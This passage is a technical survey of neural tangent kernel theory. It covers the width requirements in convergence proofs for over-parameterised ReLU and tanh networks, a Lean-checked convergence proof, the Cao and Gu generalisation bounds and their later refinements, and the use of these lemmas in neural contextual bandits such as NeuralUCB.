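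Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that any two training inputs are at least φ apart, instead of a condition on the eigenvalue. They prove that inside the ball the squared length of the gradient is at least of order φm/n² times the training loss. To do this, they must show that the gradients of different examples do not cancel. For the example with the largest error, a share of about φ/n of the units in the last hidden layer start so close to zero that a tiny random change in their weights can switch them on or off. The signals of the other examples are different enough that the same change does not switch these units for them. The random change therefore adds or removes the largest error's contribution while everything else stays fixed, so the total cannot vanish for most of these units.

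This bound plays the part of λ₀, because the squared length of the gradient is e · Ke. The width then follows from two estimates, with logarithms left out:

- The weights travel at most about n³/(φ√m) before the loss is negligible.
- The linearisation error cancels the progress of each step unless nH²ω^(1/3) is below φ/n², which means that the radius ω must be below φ³/(n⁹H⁶).

The distance travelled has to fit within the radius, so √m must be at least n¹²H⁶/φ⁴, and m at least n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸. Much of this width comes from the cube root that ReLU's kink introduces. If the linearisation error were proportional to ω, the same two estimates would require m to be at least n¹²H⁴/φ⁴. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they did not try to make the exponents small.

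In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, Zou, Cao, Zhou and Gu (2018) prove a similar result for classification losses, requiring only inputs with different labels to be at least φ apart. They argue that the distance between the closest two examples usually shrinks as the sample grows, while the gap between two classes can stay fixed. With random labels this advantage largely disappears, since two near-identical images often receive different labels.

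The table gives the conditions, up to constants, for full-batch gradient descent and a single output. Allen-Zhu et al. and Zou et al. state only that the width is polynomial in their theorems, and give the explicit powers in their proofs. Allen-Zhu et al. don't count the first hidden layer in H.

| Proof | Network and loss | Assumption on the training inputs | Width per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Zhai and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer, squared loss | No two are parallel, so λ₀ > 0 | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) |
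| Du, Lee and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation, squared loss | λ > 0 | 2^O(H) · max{n⁴/λ⁴, n/δ, n² log(Hn/δ)/λ²} |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | Residual, smooth activation, squared loss | λ > 0 | max{n⁴/(λ⁴H⁶), n²/(λ²H²), n/δ, n² log(Hn/δ)/λ²} |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU, squared loss | Every two are at least φ apart | n²⁴H¹²(log m)⁵/φ⁸ |
| Zou and colleagues | Deep ReLU, classification losses | Those with different labels are at least φ apart | n²⁶H³⁸/φ⁸, up to logarithms |

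In the residual row, λ shrinks like 1/H² because of the scaled corrections, so the first term is of order n⁴H². In the last row, the exact power of n depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the width also grows like 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss.

No practical network meets any of these conditions. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, n⁴ alone is about 6 × 10¹⁸ and n²⁴ is about 6 × 10¹¹². These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may also fit the data. Cao and Gu keep λ₀ and φ out of their width condition by comparing the trained network with a reference class.

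### Smaller widths

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, lowered the width required for deep ReLU networks from n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸ to n⁸H¹²/φ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, under the same assumptions as Allen-Zhu and colleagues. For SGD with batches of size B, they require width n¹⁷H¹²/(B⁴φ⁸). They proved a larger lower bound on the gradient and a smaller upper bound on the length of the path the weights take.

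Multiplying the largest possible gradient by the training time can greatly overestimate the length of the path, because large gradients also lower the loss quickly. If the squared gradient norm is at least c times the loss F, moving a short distance s along the path lowers F by at least about s√(cF). The whole path to zero loss is therefore at most 2√(F₀/c) long, where F₀ is the starting loss.

Zou and Gu also connect the two data assumptions by proving that, for one hidden layer and inputs that share a constant last entry, λ₀ is positive exactly when the inputs are separated, and is then at least of order φ/n². If λ₀ is as small as this bound allows, the width condition n⁶/λ₀⁴ of Du, Zhai and colleagues becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴. Zou and Gu also cite a condition by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi for one hidden layer, n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴, where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of inputs. For inputs of length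 1, ‖X‖² is at most n, so this condition is at most n⁴/λ₀⁴. If the inputs spread evenly over d dimensions, with d below n, ‖X‖² is about n/d and the condition falls to about n⁴/(d³λ₀⁴).

Changing the starting weights can also reduce the required width. Coupled initialisation creates neurons in pairs with identical input weights and gives the two members output weights of +1 and −1, so the network's starting output is exactly zero. The error then starts at −y, where y is the list of labels, and the proof doesn't need to bound a random starting output. This removes one factor of 1/δ from the width required by Du, Zhai and colleagues' proof.

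Coupling reduces the required width further if the starting weights are also larger. Multiplying every starting weight vector in the one-hidden-layer ReLU network by a factor s leaves the kernel unchanged, because the kernel depends only on which units are active. The weighted sums start s times further from zero, so the share of units that can switch falls by a factor of s. Without coupling, the starting output would also grow s-fold, and the larger errors would move the weights further and cancel this reduction. With coupling, a large enough s keeps the kernel stable at any width, so the width only has to meet the condition for the starting kernel, which is of order (n²/λ₀²) · log(n/δ). For the two inputs at 60 degrees, about 4,000 neurons are then enough, instead of 1.3 million.

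Large width is only one way to reach the kernel regime. The proofs require the weights to move little compared with the distance at which units switch on or off, and large initial weights also achieve this. Units in the resulting network rarely switch, so the network is nearly linear in its trained weights.

Other results lower the width needed to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at initialisation away from zero. This requires at least n weights, because the kernel matrix consists of inner products of n gradients, and n vectors in fewer than n dimensions are always linearly dependent. In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) prove such bounds for deep ReLU networks in which one layer has roughly n neurons and the others have almost any width, up to logarithmic factors.

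*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) lowers this to roughly n weights between two neighbouring layers, so widths of order √n can be enough. Its bound holds with high probability over the random weights and randomly drawn inputs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, √n is about 224. The fully connected network in the random-label experiment has three hidden layers of 512 neurons, which gives 262,144 weights between neighbouring hidden layers, about five times the number of images. By this count, ignoring constants and logarithms, the network is large enough, although its layers are far narrower than 50,000 neurons.

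The bounds of Nguyen and colleagues apply to the kernel at given weights. They provide the starting point for a convergence proof but don't show that the kernel stays well conditioned as the weights move, which is the step that requires the most width. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* also derives a guarantee for gradient descent. Du, Lee and colleagues had called for results of this type because realistic networks have many more parameters than examples, but not many more neurons per layer than examples.

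### A computer-checked proof

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean, with AI assistance, to check the whole convergence argument for networks with one hidden layer. Lean accepts a theorem only if a computer can check every step of its proof. Zhu knows of no earlier machine-checked proof of this kind.

The network has tanh units, the usual factor 1/√m, and neurons that start in coupled pairs. Gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers of weights, while the biases stay at their starting values. By the theorem, if λ₀ is positive and the width exceeds explicit bounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies ‖e(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² · exp(−λ₀t/2).

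The checked proof covers every step from the assumptions to the conclusion, including the starting eigenvalue, the small movement of each neuron, the stability of the kernel, and the first-exit argument that handles the mutual dependence between movement and stability. Informal proofs usually assume without proof that the flow exists and is unique. The version Zhu first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, but the final version derives it.

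The assumption that λ₀ is positive can fail. If every neuron started with zero weights and a zero bias, the tanh kernel would be the matrix of inner products of the inputs, which has a zero eigenvalue whenever n exceeds the input dimension d. Existing pen-and-paper proofs show that λ₀ is positive when the weights are Gaussian and no two inputs are parallel, but Zhu did not formalise them.

The theorem states all its constants, so the widths it requires can be computed. Zhu estimated λ₀ for ten random sets of unit-length inputs and computed the widths for a failure rate of 1%, using the smallest and the median λ₀.

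| | n = 16, d = 8 | n = 32, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated λ₀ | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
| Width for the starting kernel | 1.8 × 10⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁸ to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Width to keep the kernel stable | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row comes from Zhu's stability condition, which for tanh, inputs of length 1 and labels of ±1 works out to m > 4.5 × 10⁵ · n⁴/λ₀⁴. The powers of n and λ₀ are the same as in the sharper count for ReLU. At n = 50,000, even a λ₀ of 0.05, which is generous for so many inputs, would require about 4.5 × 10²⁹ neurons.

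Formalisation also required Zhu to choose how to measure distance between weight settings, which informal proofs often leave unspecified. If the distance is the largest movement of any single neuron, the network's second derivative can be of order √m, and the standard estimate of the linearisation error fails. With Euclidean distance, the second derivative is of order 1/√m, and the estimate gives an error of the same order, as expected. Zhu worked out the failure on paper and proved the Euclidean bound in Lean. The Lean proof uses extra assumptions that the convergence theorem does not yet supply in a matching form.

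The other finding concerns the width needed for the starting kernel. The proof uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices is likely to stray from its mean, given a bound on the variance. The standard variance bound squares the largest possible size of one neuron's contribution and multiplies by the number of independent neurons, as if every contribution had its maximum size and they all pointed the same way. For n = 16, this gives 1,024 per neuron pair in Zhu's units, while the variance estimated by simulation is between 16 and 26.

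A sharper variance bound has long been known, and Zhu does not claim it as new. The choice of bound became visible in the Lean formalisation because the checked inequality takes the variance bound as an explicit argument. To keep the starting kernel within 0.3 of its mean for 16 inputs, the standard bound requires about 400,000 neurons, while the sharper bound requires between 7,500 and 11,200, or 36 to 53 times fewer. For 32 inputs, the requirement falls from 1.7 million to between 14,200 and 18,300, or 94 to 121 times fewer. The inequality is proved in Lean, but the ratios come from simulation.

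Even with this reduction, the theorem requires impractically large widths, because the network must meet both width conditions. The width needed for a stable kernel is already at least ten million times the width needed for the starting kernel, so dividing the smaller number by 100 does not change the overall requirement. Zhu has not yet incorporated the sharper bound into the convergence theorem, and acknowledges that the theorem's practical reach is narrow.

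Scaling up the network's output would reduce the width that the stability condition requires. The coupled start gives an output of zero, so multiplying the output by a factor α leaves the starting error unchanged. It also shortens each neuron's path by a factor of α, which lowers the required width by a factor of α². With α = 10,000, the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons become roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸. The accuracy of the starting kernel would then determine the required width. Its error must be well below λ₀, which is much stricter than 0.3. Even with the sharper variance bound, Zhu estimates that an error of λ₀/2 needs about 550,000 to 1.9 million neurons for 16 to 32 training points.

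## The Cao and Gu generalisation bound

Convergence proofs for wide networks hold for random labels as well as real ones, so they cannot bound the error on new data. Cao and Gu's bound depends on the labels because it compares the trained network with a reference class of simpler functions. If some function in the class fits the training data well, a wide enough network trained by one pass of SGD has low test error.

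### The reference class and the theorem

The reference functions are linearised networks with weights close to the random start. Cao and Gu call them the neural tangent random feature (NTRF) class. For a number R, the class contains every function

f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · V,

where f₀ is the untrained network and V is a change of the weights with Frobenius norm at most R/√m in each layer. At this radius, each layer can change the output by an amount of order R, whatever the width.

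Theorem 3.3 assumes that the width m is at least of order n⁷ · log(1/δ) times a polynomial in R and L, and that the step size is a small constant times R/(m√n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected test error of the weights that SGD outputs is then at most

4 · (lowest average training loss in the NTRF class) + O(LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

The expectation is over the random choice among the n weight settings that SGD visited. In the printed statement, the probability is only over the starting weights, but the proof also relies on the random draw of the training examples.

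The first term measures how well the best reference function fits the training data. The factor 4 turns cross-entropy into an error rate and is larger than necessary. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a factor of 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 would be enough. With the factor 4, the bound is below the 50% error rate of random guessing only if some reference function has an average loss below 0.125.

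The term LR/√n limits how much worse SGD can do than the best function in the reference class, since SGD is still learning as it sees the data. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Raising R enlarges the class, which lowers the first term and raises LR/√n. At R = 0 the class contains only the untrained network, whose average loss is typically about 0.8, so the bound is above 3. At R = 10, with L = 5 and 50,000 examples, LR/√n is 0.22 before any constant.

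### From one pass of SGD to test error

Let Wᵢ be the weights just before SGD uses example i, and let W* be any weight setting within R/√m of the random start in each layer. Suppose for now that every Wᵢ stays in the ball where the loss is nearly convex. Rearranging the near-convexity inequality of Lemma 4.2 gives

Lᵢ(Wᵢ) − Lᵢ(W*) ≤ ∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ) · (Wᵢ − W*) + ε.

The SGD step subtracts η∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ) from the weights, so the squared distance to W* changes according to

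‖Wᵢ₊₁ − W*‖² = ‖Wᵢ − W*‖² − 2η∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ) · (Wᵢ − W*) + η²‖∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ)‖².

Whenever SGD has a much larger loss than W* on an example, the middle term is large and the step brings the weights closer to W*. This cannot happen often, because the starting distance is small. Summing over all n steps cancels every distance except the first and the last. The first is at most LR²/m, and dropping the last only weakens the bound. The squared gradient length is at most of order Lm, and therefore

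L₁(W₁) + … + Lₙ(Wₙ) ≤ L₁(W*) + … + Lₙ(W*) + LR²/(2ηm) + O(ηLmn) + nε.

The term with 1/η grows as the step size η shrinks, while the next term grows with η. With η of order R/(m√n), both are of order LR√n, and choosing ε of order LR/√n makes nε the same order. Dividing by n shows that the average loss over the training steps exceeds that of W* by at most order LR/√n. This holds for every W* in the ball, including the one that is best in hindsight.

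The sum on the left contains the loss on each example before SGD trained on it. The weights Wᵢ depend only on the first i − 1 examples, so the loss on example i is an unbiased estimate of their test error. By a standard result from online learning, the average of these n losses is within √(2 log(1/δ)/n) of the average test error of the n weight settings, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 12,000 examples and δ = 1%, that margin is 0.028. The algorithm outputs one of the n settings at random because the expected error of a random setting equals this average test error.

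The conversion fails on a second pass through the data because the weights then already depend on every example. Cao and Gu point out in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-Parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* that it also fails for full-batch gradient descent.

The last step replaces the network at W* with its linearised version, which belongs to the NTRF class. By the near-linearity lemma, the two differ by at most order R^(4/3) · L³ · √log m · m^(−1/6). This difference is below LR/√n once m is at least of order R²L¹²(log m)³n³.

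### Where the seventh power comes from

The larger power, n⁷, comes from the assumption that SGD stays in the ball. The proof multiplies the number of steps by the longest possible step. Each step moves a layer by at most order η√m, so n steps move it by at most order R√n/√m, which is √n times the radius of the reference class. This distance has to fit within the limit of Lemma 4.2. With ε of order LR/√n and logarithms left out, the condition is

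R√n/√m ≤ L⁻⁶ · m^(−3/8) · (LR/√n)^(3/4), or m^(1/8) ≥ R^(1/4) · L^(21/4) · n^(7/8).

Raising both sides to the eighth power gives m ≥ R²L⁴²n⁷. The path length contributes a factor of n⁴, and the accuracy required of near-convexity contributes the remaining n³.

For 12,000 examples, n⁷ is about 3.6 × 10²⁸, and at L = 5 the factor L⁴² adds 29 orders of magnitude. Imposing the two radius conditions behind Lemma 4.2 separately lowers L⁴² to L¹² but leaves n⁷ unchanged. Cao and Gu name the width condition as the main thing to improve.

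### The kernel form of the bound

Applying the theorem requires knowing how large R must be for the NTRF class to fit the data. Corollary 3.10 gives this value using kernel regression. Let Θ be the limiting NTK matrix on the training inputs, and let ỹ be any list of targets with the same signs as the labels and absolute values of at least 1, such as the labels themselves.

Let B be the output at which the cross-entropy falls to 1/√n, and let B′ be the largest absolute value of the untrained network's output on the training set. For 12,000 examples, B is about 4.7. Cao and Gu look for a weight change V that adds (B + B′)ỹᵢ to the output at each xᵢ. The initial output can cancel at most B′ of this, so every final output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least B. Every loss is then at most 1/√n, and the first term of the theorem is at most 4/√n.

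The shortest such V is the kernel regression solution. Its squared length is about (B + B′)² · ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/m, where ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ is the inner product of ỹ with Θ⁻¹ỹ. This V belongs to the NTRF class if R is of order (B + B′)√(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ), and the theorem then gives a test error of at most

Õ(L · √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n)) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n))

for the best choice of ỹ. The tilde hides the factor B + B′, and the corollary names no explicit width.

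Minimising ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ over the allowed targets is the support vector machine problem. The minimum is 1/γ², where γ is the margin, the largest possible distance between the nearest feature vector and a plane through the origin that separates the two classes. The kernel bound is therefore of order L/(γ√n).

For the two inputs at 60 degrees from the earlier kernel example, with eigenvalues 2.276 and 0.724, the root √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) is 1/√2.276 ≈ 0.66 for equal labels and 1/√0.724 ≈ 1.18 for opposite ones. If the inputs are 10 degrees apart, the values become 0.58 and 4.5. Fitting opposite labels to nearby inputs requires a large weight change, which makes the bound worse. Two examples are too few for a useful guarantee, so only the comparison matters.

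### Two earlier bounds

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar bound for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They train only the hidden weights, by gradient descent on the squared loss, until the network fits the data. The leading term of their bound is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), where H is the part of the kernel matrix that comes from the hidden weights. The proof shows that training moves the weights a total distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), and that the set of networks whose weights are within a distance D of their starting values has Rademacher complexity of about D/√(2n). The proof requires small starting weights and a width polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ.

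Cao and Gu describe their bound as sharper because Θ equals H plus a contribution from the last layer, which can only lower the root. In the example at 60 degrees, H has eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3, so its roots are 1.22 and 1.73, compared with 0.66 and 1.18 for Θ. But this comparison leaves out the factor B + B′ and the constants. The earlier bound has an explicit constant of √2 and no logarithm in its leading term, so it is probably smaller at 12,000 examples. The newer bound's main advantage is that it covers deep networks with every layer trained.

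The work on one hidden layer also shows when the root shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the labels are (β · x)ᵖ for some unit vector β, where p is 1 or even, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p however many examples there are. With 12,000 examples, the leading term is at most about 0.04 for p = 1 and 0.15 for p = 4.

Cao and Gu's February 2019 paper, on full-batch gradient descent, takes a different route because the online conversion is not available. Its Theorem 4.5 bounds the test error of all networks in a ball around the start at once. For a ball of radius R/√m, the gap between training and test error is at most of order

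LR/√n + L⁴R^(4/3)m^(−1/6),

up to logarithms. Theorem 4.7 then shows that gradient descent reaches a training error of ε while staying within such a ball, with R of order 1/ε. Putting this R into the gap and requiring the result to be at most ε gives the sample size and the width. The term 1/(ε√n) requires n to be at least of order ε⁻⁴, and the term ε^(−4/3)m^(−1/6) requires m to be at least of order ε⁻¹⁴.

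Theorem 4.7 assumes that the gradient stays large until the data are fitted. Cao and Gu prove this when the classes can be separated by a margin, either by an infinitely wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and bounded output weights or by the kernel of the last hidden layer. If we assume only that the training inputs are distinct, the lower limit on the gradient shrinks as n grows and the generalisation bound becomes useless. This is unavoidable because data with random labels also satisfy that assumption.

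Under the same margin assumption, the SGD theorem needs only about ε⁻² examples. For a target error of 10%, with constants set to 1, this is 100 examples instead of 10,000. Both papers require the same width, since n⁷ at n = ε⁻² is ε⁻¹⁴, or 10¹⁴ neurons per layer at this target error.

### The MNIST calculation

Cao and Gu computed the leading terms of both bounds for a five-layer fully connected network that separates the digit 3 from the digit 8 in MNIST. For Theorem 3.3, they searched the NTRF class for the function with the lowest training loss at several values of R and m. The term fell as R grew, because a larger R enlarges the class. For Corollary 3.10, they computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) after flipping a fraction of the labels at random. This value rose with the fraction flipped and could exceed 1 when half were flipped, making the labels purely random. They conclude that the bounds are "very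 informative on real-world datasets".

The calculation only partly supports that conclusion. The corollary multiplies the root by L and by B + B′. With L = 5 and the roughly 12,000 threes and eights in the MNIST training set, the product of these factors is at least 23, excluding the unstated constant, so the root would have to be below about 0.02 for the bound to beat guessing. Cao and Gu describe their figure as an upper limit on the bound because they used y instead of the best ỹ, but this holds only if the omitted factors are ignored. They also do not compare either term with the test error of a trained network.

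Even a little label noise is enough to spoil the kernel bound. If each label flips independently with probability p, the average of yᵀΘ⁻¹y is

(1 − 2p)² · S + 4p(1 − p) · tr(Θ⁻¹),

where S is the value for the true labels and tr(Θ⁻¹) is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues. The diagonal entries of Θ are (L + 1)/2 = 3, which forces tr(Θ⁻¹) to be at least n/3. With purely random labels, the root is therefore about 0.58 or more, however many examples there are. With 1% of labels flipped, it is still at least 0.11, and multiplying by L = 5 alone gives 0.57, which is worse than guessing. The trouble is that the kernel bound asks for a function that fits every label, including the wrong ones. Theorem 3.3 does not, since its reference function may misclassify some training examples and pay for them in the first term.

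No network that anyone could train meets the width condition either, so the numbers are properties of the data and the kernel, not guarantees for an actual network.

Cao and Gu's bound better supports qualitative claims. Above the required width, it does not grow with m. Older bounds that apply to all networks near initialisation grow like √m under the same conditions, which is a factor of a thousand at a million neurons. The root also separates real from random labels, and it can be computed from the training data before any network is trained. Arora and colleagues tested the corresponding root for one hidden layer on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and did measure the test error. As they replaced more labels with random ones, the root closely followed the rise in test error. The root therefore tracks how hard the data are to learn, even though the bound is vacuous at practical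 sizes.

### Widths that grow with the logarithm of n

The power n⁷ is an artefact of the proof, at least for data that the kernel can separate. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) showed this for one hidden ReLU layer with fixed output weights in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. They assume that the limiting kernel of the hidden weights separates the classes by a margin γ, with a separating function that is bounded everywhere. This margin is at most 1/2.

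Their proof uses the fact that doubling the hidden weights of such a network doubles its output, so that ∇f(W) · W = f(W) exactly. The linear model at the current weights therefore reproduces the network's current output with no error. The features still change when units switch on or off, but this only has to leave part of the margin intact. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the output grows, so a training loss of ε requires the reference weights to move only a distance proportional to log(1/ε)/γ. To reach that loss, they require a width of

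m ≥ 4096λ²/γ⁶, with λ = (4/γ) · (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)).

The theorem's constants are all explicit, so the required width can be calculated. It is about 2.2 billion neurons for 12,000 examples, δ and ε of 1%, and the largest possible margin of 1/2. A thousand times as many examples would raise it by only about 20%. With 12,000 examples, the bound on the test error is about 6.85, and it falls below 0.5 only at about three million examples.

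The required width still depends on the data through the margin γ. For random labels γ is at most of order 1/√n, so the factor 1/γ⁸ grows at least like n⁴ and the width is again polynomial in n. For structured data γ can be much larger. Ji and Telgarsky consider inputs with d coordinates in which the label depends only on which of the first two is non-zero, while the others are random noise. There γ is at least 1/(60d), even though the data can contain up to 2ᵈ points. They also show that the width must depend on γ in this kind of proof. If a network for these data has fewer than about √d/4 neurons, then half of the time there are four points that its initial features cannot separate. Such a network might still learn the task, but not in the kernel regime.

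The identity ∇f(W) · W = f(W) fails for deep networks with all layers trained, because each layer contributes one copy of f(W) to the inner product. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, obtained a similar result for these networks by changing Cao and Gu's proof in two places. Both changes use the original near-linearity and gradient lemmas.

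One change is to the bound on how far the weights move. The inequality that bounds the total loss also bounds the distance to W*, because distance cannot be negative. If W* fits the data well, the weights stay within order √L · R/√m of their starting values, instead of √n · R/√m. On its own, this would change the required width from R²L⁴²n⁷ to R²L⁴⁶n³.

The other concerns the linearisation error. In Cao and Gu's proof, this error adds a fixed amount ε to the loss at every step, so it has to be as small as the target error. But the error affects the loss only after being multiplied by the derivative of the cross-entropy, which is never larger in absolute value than the cross-entropy itself. An output error of 1/8 therefore changes the loss by at most an eighth of its value, however small the loss is. The linearisation error can be a constant that doesn't depend on the target error, and the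 width condition becomes m ≥ R⁸L²², up to logarithms.

If the NTRF class separates the data by a margin γ, an R of order (√log(n/δ) + log(1/ε))/γ suffices, and the width depends on n only through logarithms. The result for SGD also has a better rate. The expected test error is at most

8L²R²/n + 8 log(2/δ)/n + 24 · (lowest average training loss in the NTRF class),

so the first term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The factor in front of the training loss rises from 4 to 24, which matters when no reference function fits the data almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues allow a fraction ρ of the training examples to violate the margin, which adds at most order ρR to the training loss.

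The polynomial in depth is large: at L = 5 and R = 1, the factor L²² alone is 2.4 × 10¹⁵. If the only assumption is that inputs with different labels lie some distance apart, R has to grow like n^(3/2) and the width like n¹², and the bounds on the test error become vacuous.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

For full-batch gradient descent, Chen and colleagues' bound still had a rate of 1/√n, and for widths below n it contained the factor 4ᴸ. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) improved the rate and removed the factor in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. For networks with H = L − 1 hidden layers and data that the NTK separates by a margin γ, they prove a test loss of order H⁶/(nγ²) at a width of order H¹⁶/γ⁸, up to logarithms. The rate 1/(nγ²) is the best possible for support vector machines, so only the depth factor can still be improved. Much of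 the gain comes from a tighter count of the units that switch near the reference weights, which gives a smaller Rademacher complexity for the networks that gradient descent visits.

Li and colleagues prefer a margin to the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ because λ₀ tends to zero as the number of examples grows, while the margin can stay fixed. A width condition that contains 1/λ₀, as in the convergence proofs, therefore becomes stricter with more data. The table compares the results, without constants and logarithms, when some reference function fits the training data almost perfectly. R is then of order 1/γ, although the definition of the margin varies between papers.

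| Result | Training | Hidden layers | Width | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | One pass of SGD | Any number | R²L⁴²n⁷ | LR/√n |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Gradient descent | One | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Ji and Telgarsky | One pass of SGD | One | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradient descent | Any number | L²²R⁸ | 4ᴸL²R√(m/n) for m below n |
| Chen and colleagues | One pass of SGD | Any number | L²²R⁸ | L²R²/n |
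| Li and colleagues | Gradient descent | Any number | H¹⁶/γ⁸ | H⁶/(γ²n) |

With γ = 1 and four hidden layers, the width required in the last row is still about 4 × 10⁹ if the constants are 1. The required width essentially no longer depends on the sample size, but its dependence on depth and margin now keeps these theorems from applying to real networks.

All of these results concern classification. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study regression with the squared loss, for both gradient descent and SGD, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*. They describe the earlier theorems on deep networks, including both of Cao and Gu's, as limited to classification with separated data. This description is slightly too narrow for Theorem 3.3, which holds for any labels but guarantees a small error only if the NTRF class fits them.

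Their bound on the excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible predictor, is of order n^(−2β/(2β + c)). Here β measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's set of functions is. With c = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2) for β = 1/2 and n^(−2/3) for β = 1. No method can achieve a faster rate for all targets of the given smoothness.

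The proof goes from the network to its linearised version, then to kernel gradient descent at finite width and finally at infinite width, bounding the gap at each step. Cao and Gu's lemmas hold at the n training inputs, but the error is an average over new data, so this proof needs estimates that hold for every possible input. Zhou and colleagues extend the lemmas to the whole sphere and show that the finite-width kernel differs from its limit by at most order √(dL) · m^(−1/6) everywhere. An earlier estimate of this kind grew exponentially with depth.

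The theorem requires a width that is again polynomial in n, and also in L and d. Its rate is one that kernel methods already achieve, so the theorem shows that a wide enough deep network learns as well as its kernel but gives no reason to expect it to do better.

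## How later proofs reuse the Cao and Gu lemmas

Cao and Gu's theorem covers only one pass of SGD over independent examples, but their lemmas apply to any training method that keeps the weights near their initial values. Once the weights are shown to stay this close, a linear model can approximate the deep network with small error, and existing theorems about linear models can be applied. Several papers have done this for bandit problems, where Cao and Gu's theorem does not apply because the algorithm chooses its own data.

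### NeuralUCB

A contextual bandit problem lasts T rounds. In each round the algorithm receives K feature vectors, called contexts, one for each available action. It picks one action and observes a noisy reward for that action only. For example, a website might choose which of K articles to show each visitor. The regret is the total gap in expected reward between the best actions and the chosen ones, and it grows more slowly than T if the algorithm learns.

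If the expected reward is a linear function of the context x, a standard method is to fit it by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and pick the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the predicted reward plus a bonus proportional to √(xᵀZ⁻¹x). Here Z is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all contexts chosen so far. With λ = 1, after 99 choices of the same unit vector, the square root is 0.1 for that vector and 1 for any perpendicular unit vector. The bonus therefore favours actions whose contexts point in directions rarely chosen so far.

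Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, extend this method to neural networks. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, uses the gradient g of the network's output, divided by √m, in place of the context. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute f(x) + γ√(gᵀZ⁻¹g/m) for every action, where γ scales the bonus, and pick the action with the largest value.
2. Add ggᵀ/m for the chosen action to Z.
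3. Retrain the network from its random start θ₀ on all rewards so far, with the penalty (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² added to the squared loss.

The theory allows any expected reward function h with values between 0 and 1. There are at most TK contexts and a wide network has far more weights, so some linear function of the gradients at initialisation matches h exactly at every context, including those of future rounds. The required weight change has length at most √(2hᵀH⁻¹h/m), where H is the limiting NTK matrix on all TK contexts and h is the vector of expected rewards at those contexts. The term √(hᵀH⁻¹h) also appears in Cao and Gu's kernel bound, with labels in place of rewards.

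The match requires the kernel at initialisation to be accurate to within λ₀/(2TK) for every pair of contexts, which in turn requires a width of order T⁴K⁴L⁶/λ₀⁴. The factor L⁶ comes from a version of Arora and colleagues' finite-width kernel bound that has a lower power of depth than the version given earlier.

### Where the lemmas enter

The penalty keeps the weights near their initial values, as it does in the classification proof by Plenk and colleagues. The untrained network outputs zero and rewards are of order 1, so the loss at the initial weights on t rounds of data is at most about t/2. The weights therefore move at most √(t/(mλ)). Zhou and colleagues allow twice this distance.

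Proofs for neural bandits use Cao and Gu's Lemma 4.1 to replace the network's prediction with the gradient times the weight change. Cao and Gu's Lemma B.3 bounds the length of the gradients, which limits the size of the matrix Z and of the training steps. A theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues shows that the gradients at the trained weights stay close to those at the start. The problem is then a linear bandit with small errors, and a 2011 confidence bound for linear bandits by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues completes the proof.

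The paper states both lemmas with an explicit window for the distance τ that the weights may travel:

C₁ · m^(−3/2) L^(−3/2) (log(TKL²/δ))^(3/2) ≤ τ ≤ C₂ · L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2).

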